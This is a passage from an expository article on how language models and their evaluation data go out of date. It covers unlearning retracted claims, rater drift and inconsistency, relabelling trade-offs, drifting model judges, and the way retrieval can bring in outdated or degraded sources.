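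where $q$ is a question, $a$ its answer and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so the model does better by making the invalid answer less probable. The second term penalises it for losing knowledge the developer wants to keep.

Paul and colleagues wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, in different forms. They trained a model to forget the answers in one set and tested it on both. If the model has forgotten the claim itself, it should fail on both sets. The table gives the share of exact answers for the retracted papers after training on the first set. "Gradient difference" is the formula above. The "preference method" is related to direct preference optimisation, but uses only rejected answers and adds a term to preserve the knowledge the model should keep.

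| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from related papers, to be kept | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| after gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 86.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 83.7% | 64.8% |
| after gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 85.0% | 64.7% |
| after preference method | 33.1% | 12.8% | 66.2% | 51.1% |

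With gradient difference, the models stopped giving many of the answers they had trained on but could still answer most of the other questions about the same claims. The preference method removed Llama's answers to both sets of questions, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 13.7 points and removed much of what it had learned from related papers.

The researchers conclude that current methods suppress answers to particular forms of a question but leave the underlying claim in place. That is mostly right, but the forgetting sometimes spread. When they trained OLMo on the second set instead, its score on the first fell from 87.9% to 54.9%, and its score on related papers fell from 87.3% to 68.3%. Claims in a field depend on one another, so a method that removes one more thoroughly will probably also damage what the model knows about related claims. If newer evidence has replaced a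 claim, the developer would still have to teach the model the new one after making it forget the old one.

### Raters who change their minds

Labels can also go out of date when neither the world nor the evidence has changed. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people, companies and other names from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners wrote or approved criteria for a good output, graded outputs thumbs up or down, and saw which automatic checks agreed with their grades.

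The nine practitioners' criteria shifted as they graded, a pattern the researchers call criteria drift. Five wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted one they already had. Two had required every name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most were. One practitioner twice gave a thumbs down to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Such grades would look reliable in an audit even though they don't reflect the rater's opinion.

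A study of nine people who worked on tweets for up to 40 minutes is weak evidence about how raters judge facts, especially since several of the criteria concerned format. But the same mechanism seems likely to apply to facts. Someone rating medical answers might accept an uncited dose at first, then start marking such answers down after catching a few wrong ones. Unlike teachers who revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays, paid raters usually can't go back and change their earlier ratings.

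Studies find that people often judge the same item differently when they see it again. *Consistency is Key* (2025) reports that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and that researchers rarely publish checks for this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice more often when they had first called one answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%).

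Inconsistent ratings don't necessarily show that anybody's standards have changed. If each person has a settled favourite and picks it 80% of the time, their choices in two sessions will match in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of cases even if nobody changes their mind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found one person who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which looks more like having no opinion than revising one. Inconsistent raters can also skew the results. In a set of harm ratings from the same paper, the less consistent raters scored content as 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

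Drift shows up as a change in one direction over time. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, contains a small example. Two annotators marked sentences as annoying or not, among other labels. In comparable groups of sentences, one annotator marked 5.6% as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which that person labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Labels may vary more over longer intervals. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes several times, five weeks to ten months apart. The divisions stayed much the same, but agreement on the purpose of each episode was low. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one reader and there were no right answers to check against.

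A shift that all raters share is the hardest to detect. If all the raters grow stricter, a model's scores fall just as if the model had got worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that it can't rule out such a shift in its own data. It advises giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on throughout, which would expose one rater's drift but not a drift they all share.

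### Dates, relabelling and fixed reference items

Dating every label takes little effort and helps a developer decide what to check, though it fixes nothing by itself. Jiang and colleagues found that only 2% to 20% of the questions in their five tests had answers that could change, so a developer who knows each answer's date and whether it is time-sensitive can leave the great majority alone. For ratings, it is more useful to record which version of the instructions was in force, because a date means little without knowing when the instructions changed.

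Relabelling helps only if the new labels are more accurate than the old ones. Suppose a program replaces each gold answer with one from a web search and is right 90% of the time, about the accuracy Jiang and colleagues measured. If 30% of the old answers have gone out of date, the answer key improves from 70% correct to 90%. If only 5% have, it falls from 95% to 90%. A developer should relabel automatically only where answers go out of date more often than the search gets them wrong, and have people check the rest.

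When a standard changes, a model judge can apply the new rules to old answers far more cheaply than people can. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) points out that written definitions change often and that retraining every group of annotators whenever they change costs too much, while a model reads the current text for each item. On whether a conversation showed an intent to commit non-violent crime, three models working from the same definitions were not unanimous in 84 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 301 for three people. For harassment, the figures were 38 for the models and 43 for the people. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) documents model judges that contradict themselves when they grade the same thing again.

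Developers also need to know when a judge has changed, because a company can update the model behind it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items. If the judge's scores on these items move, the change is in the judge rather than the system it is grading. The method works only as long as the labels stay correct. For example, if a label still gives China as the most populous country, the method will flag a judge that has correctly learned it is now India.

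### Time stamps, retraining and retrieval

Time stamps in training text should help a model keep two versions of a fact apart, much as web addresses do. In the example with 1,000 old pages and 100 new ones, a model that had learned to separate them perfectly would give the current answer if the prompt included the current date. Without a date, it would lean towards the old answer, because most of the pages are old. Putting the current date in the prompt is therefore as important as dating the documents.

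A stamp could also fail, as explicit warnings did in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, if nothing else in the training text contradicts the old pages.

Retraining on newer text adds new facts but doesn't remove the old ones. Jiang and colleagues published results for Llama 2, from July 2023, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released a year later. Averaged over the five tests, the newer model matched current facts 5.1 points more often and the old answer keys 8.1 points more often. Questions whose answers haven't changed count towards both figures. The two models differ in more than the age of their text, and the tests may have leaked into the newer one's training data. Still, a later release date evidently doesn't guarantee that a model prefers the later answer. Larger Qwen models did lean more towards current facts than smaller ones trained at the same time.

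Retrieval puts the current source in the prompt, so the model can use it even if older pages outnumber it in the training data. Vladika and colleagues tried the simplest version, adding the abstract of the first PubMed search result to each of their 512 questions. Scores against the latest verdicts rose for all five models tested, by 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 16.2 for the small Qwen 2.5. The final scores were still between 35 and 42 out of 100, probably in part because the first search result isn't always the latest review.

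Even when Zeng and colleagues supplied the right document, the best model fully incorporated only 78% of changes. Telling Qwen3 4B to favor the updated evidence over conflicting older guidance cut outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. Incomplete updates were a bigger problem than outdated advice, but the share of changes the model fully incorporated rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be chance.

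Marking the source can help at this stage. Thelwall's set of sound articles accidentally included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the three models recognised the retractions in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but the models recognised 12% to 18% of famous retractions when they had to rely on memory.

### When the trusted source has gone bad

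Retrieval can also bring in outdated text. Each BoolQ question comes with a supporting passage, and by 2025 many of these passages were out of date. Jiang and colleagues asked the questions with and without them. GPT-4o mini matched current facts 4.4 points more often than the old answer key without the passage, but matched the old key 14.9 points more often with it. Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, shifted 20.7 points towards the old key when given the passage. Both models did better from memory. Llama 2, which already leaned towards the old answers, barely changed.

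A habit of following the supplied text helps when the text is newer than the model's memory and hurts when it is older. Comparing dates solves these easy cases, but it doesn't help when an up-to-date source has become unreliable, such as a medical site that once had editors and now publishes whatever advertisers send. The site's new pages carry recent dates and an address that the model may have learned to trust, and the model's earlier training would contain no sign of the change.

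A developer who tracks a site's accuracy has to choose how much history to count. Suppose a site was right 95% of the time for years and has just dropped to 60%. After ten checks since the drop, its score over the last 100 checks would still be about 91.5%, and the developer would go on trusting it. Its expected score over the last ten alone would be 60%, which would reveal the drop. But a site that is still right 95% of the time has about a one in twelve chance of getting two or more of any ten answers wrong, so a developer who used the short record would also reject many good sites. This would be most likely where checking is hard and the checkers make mistakes.

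A developer who replaces an old answer as soon as one trusted site reports a change will be current within a day, but will adopt that site's errors just as quickly. Waiting for a second site to confirm the change blocks most of those errors, provided the second site didn't copy the first. It also means the model gives the old answer for longer, which may be harmless for a population figure but dangerous for a drug warning.
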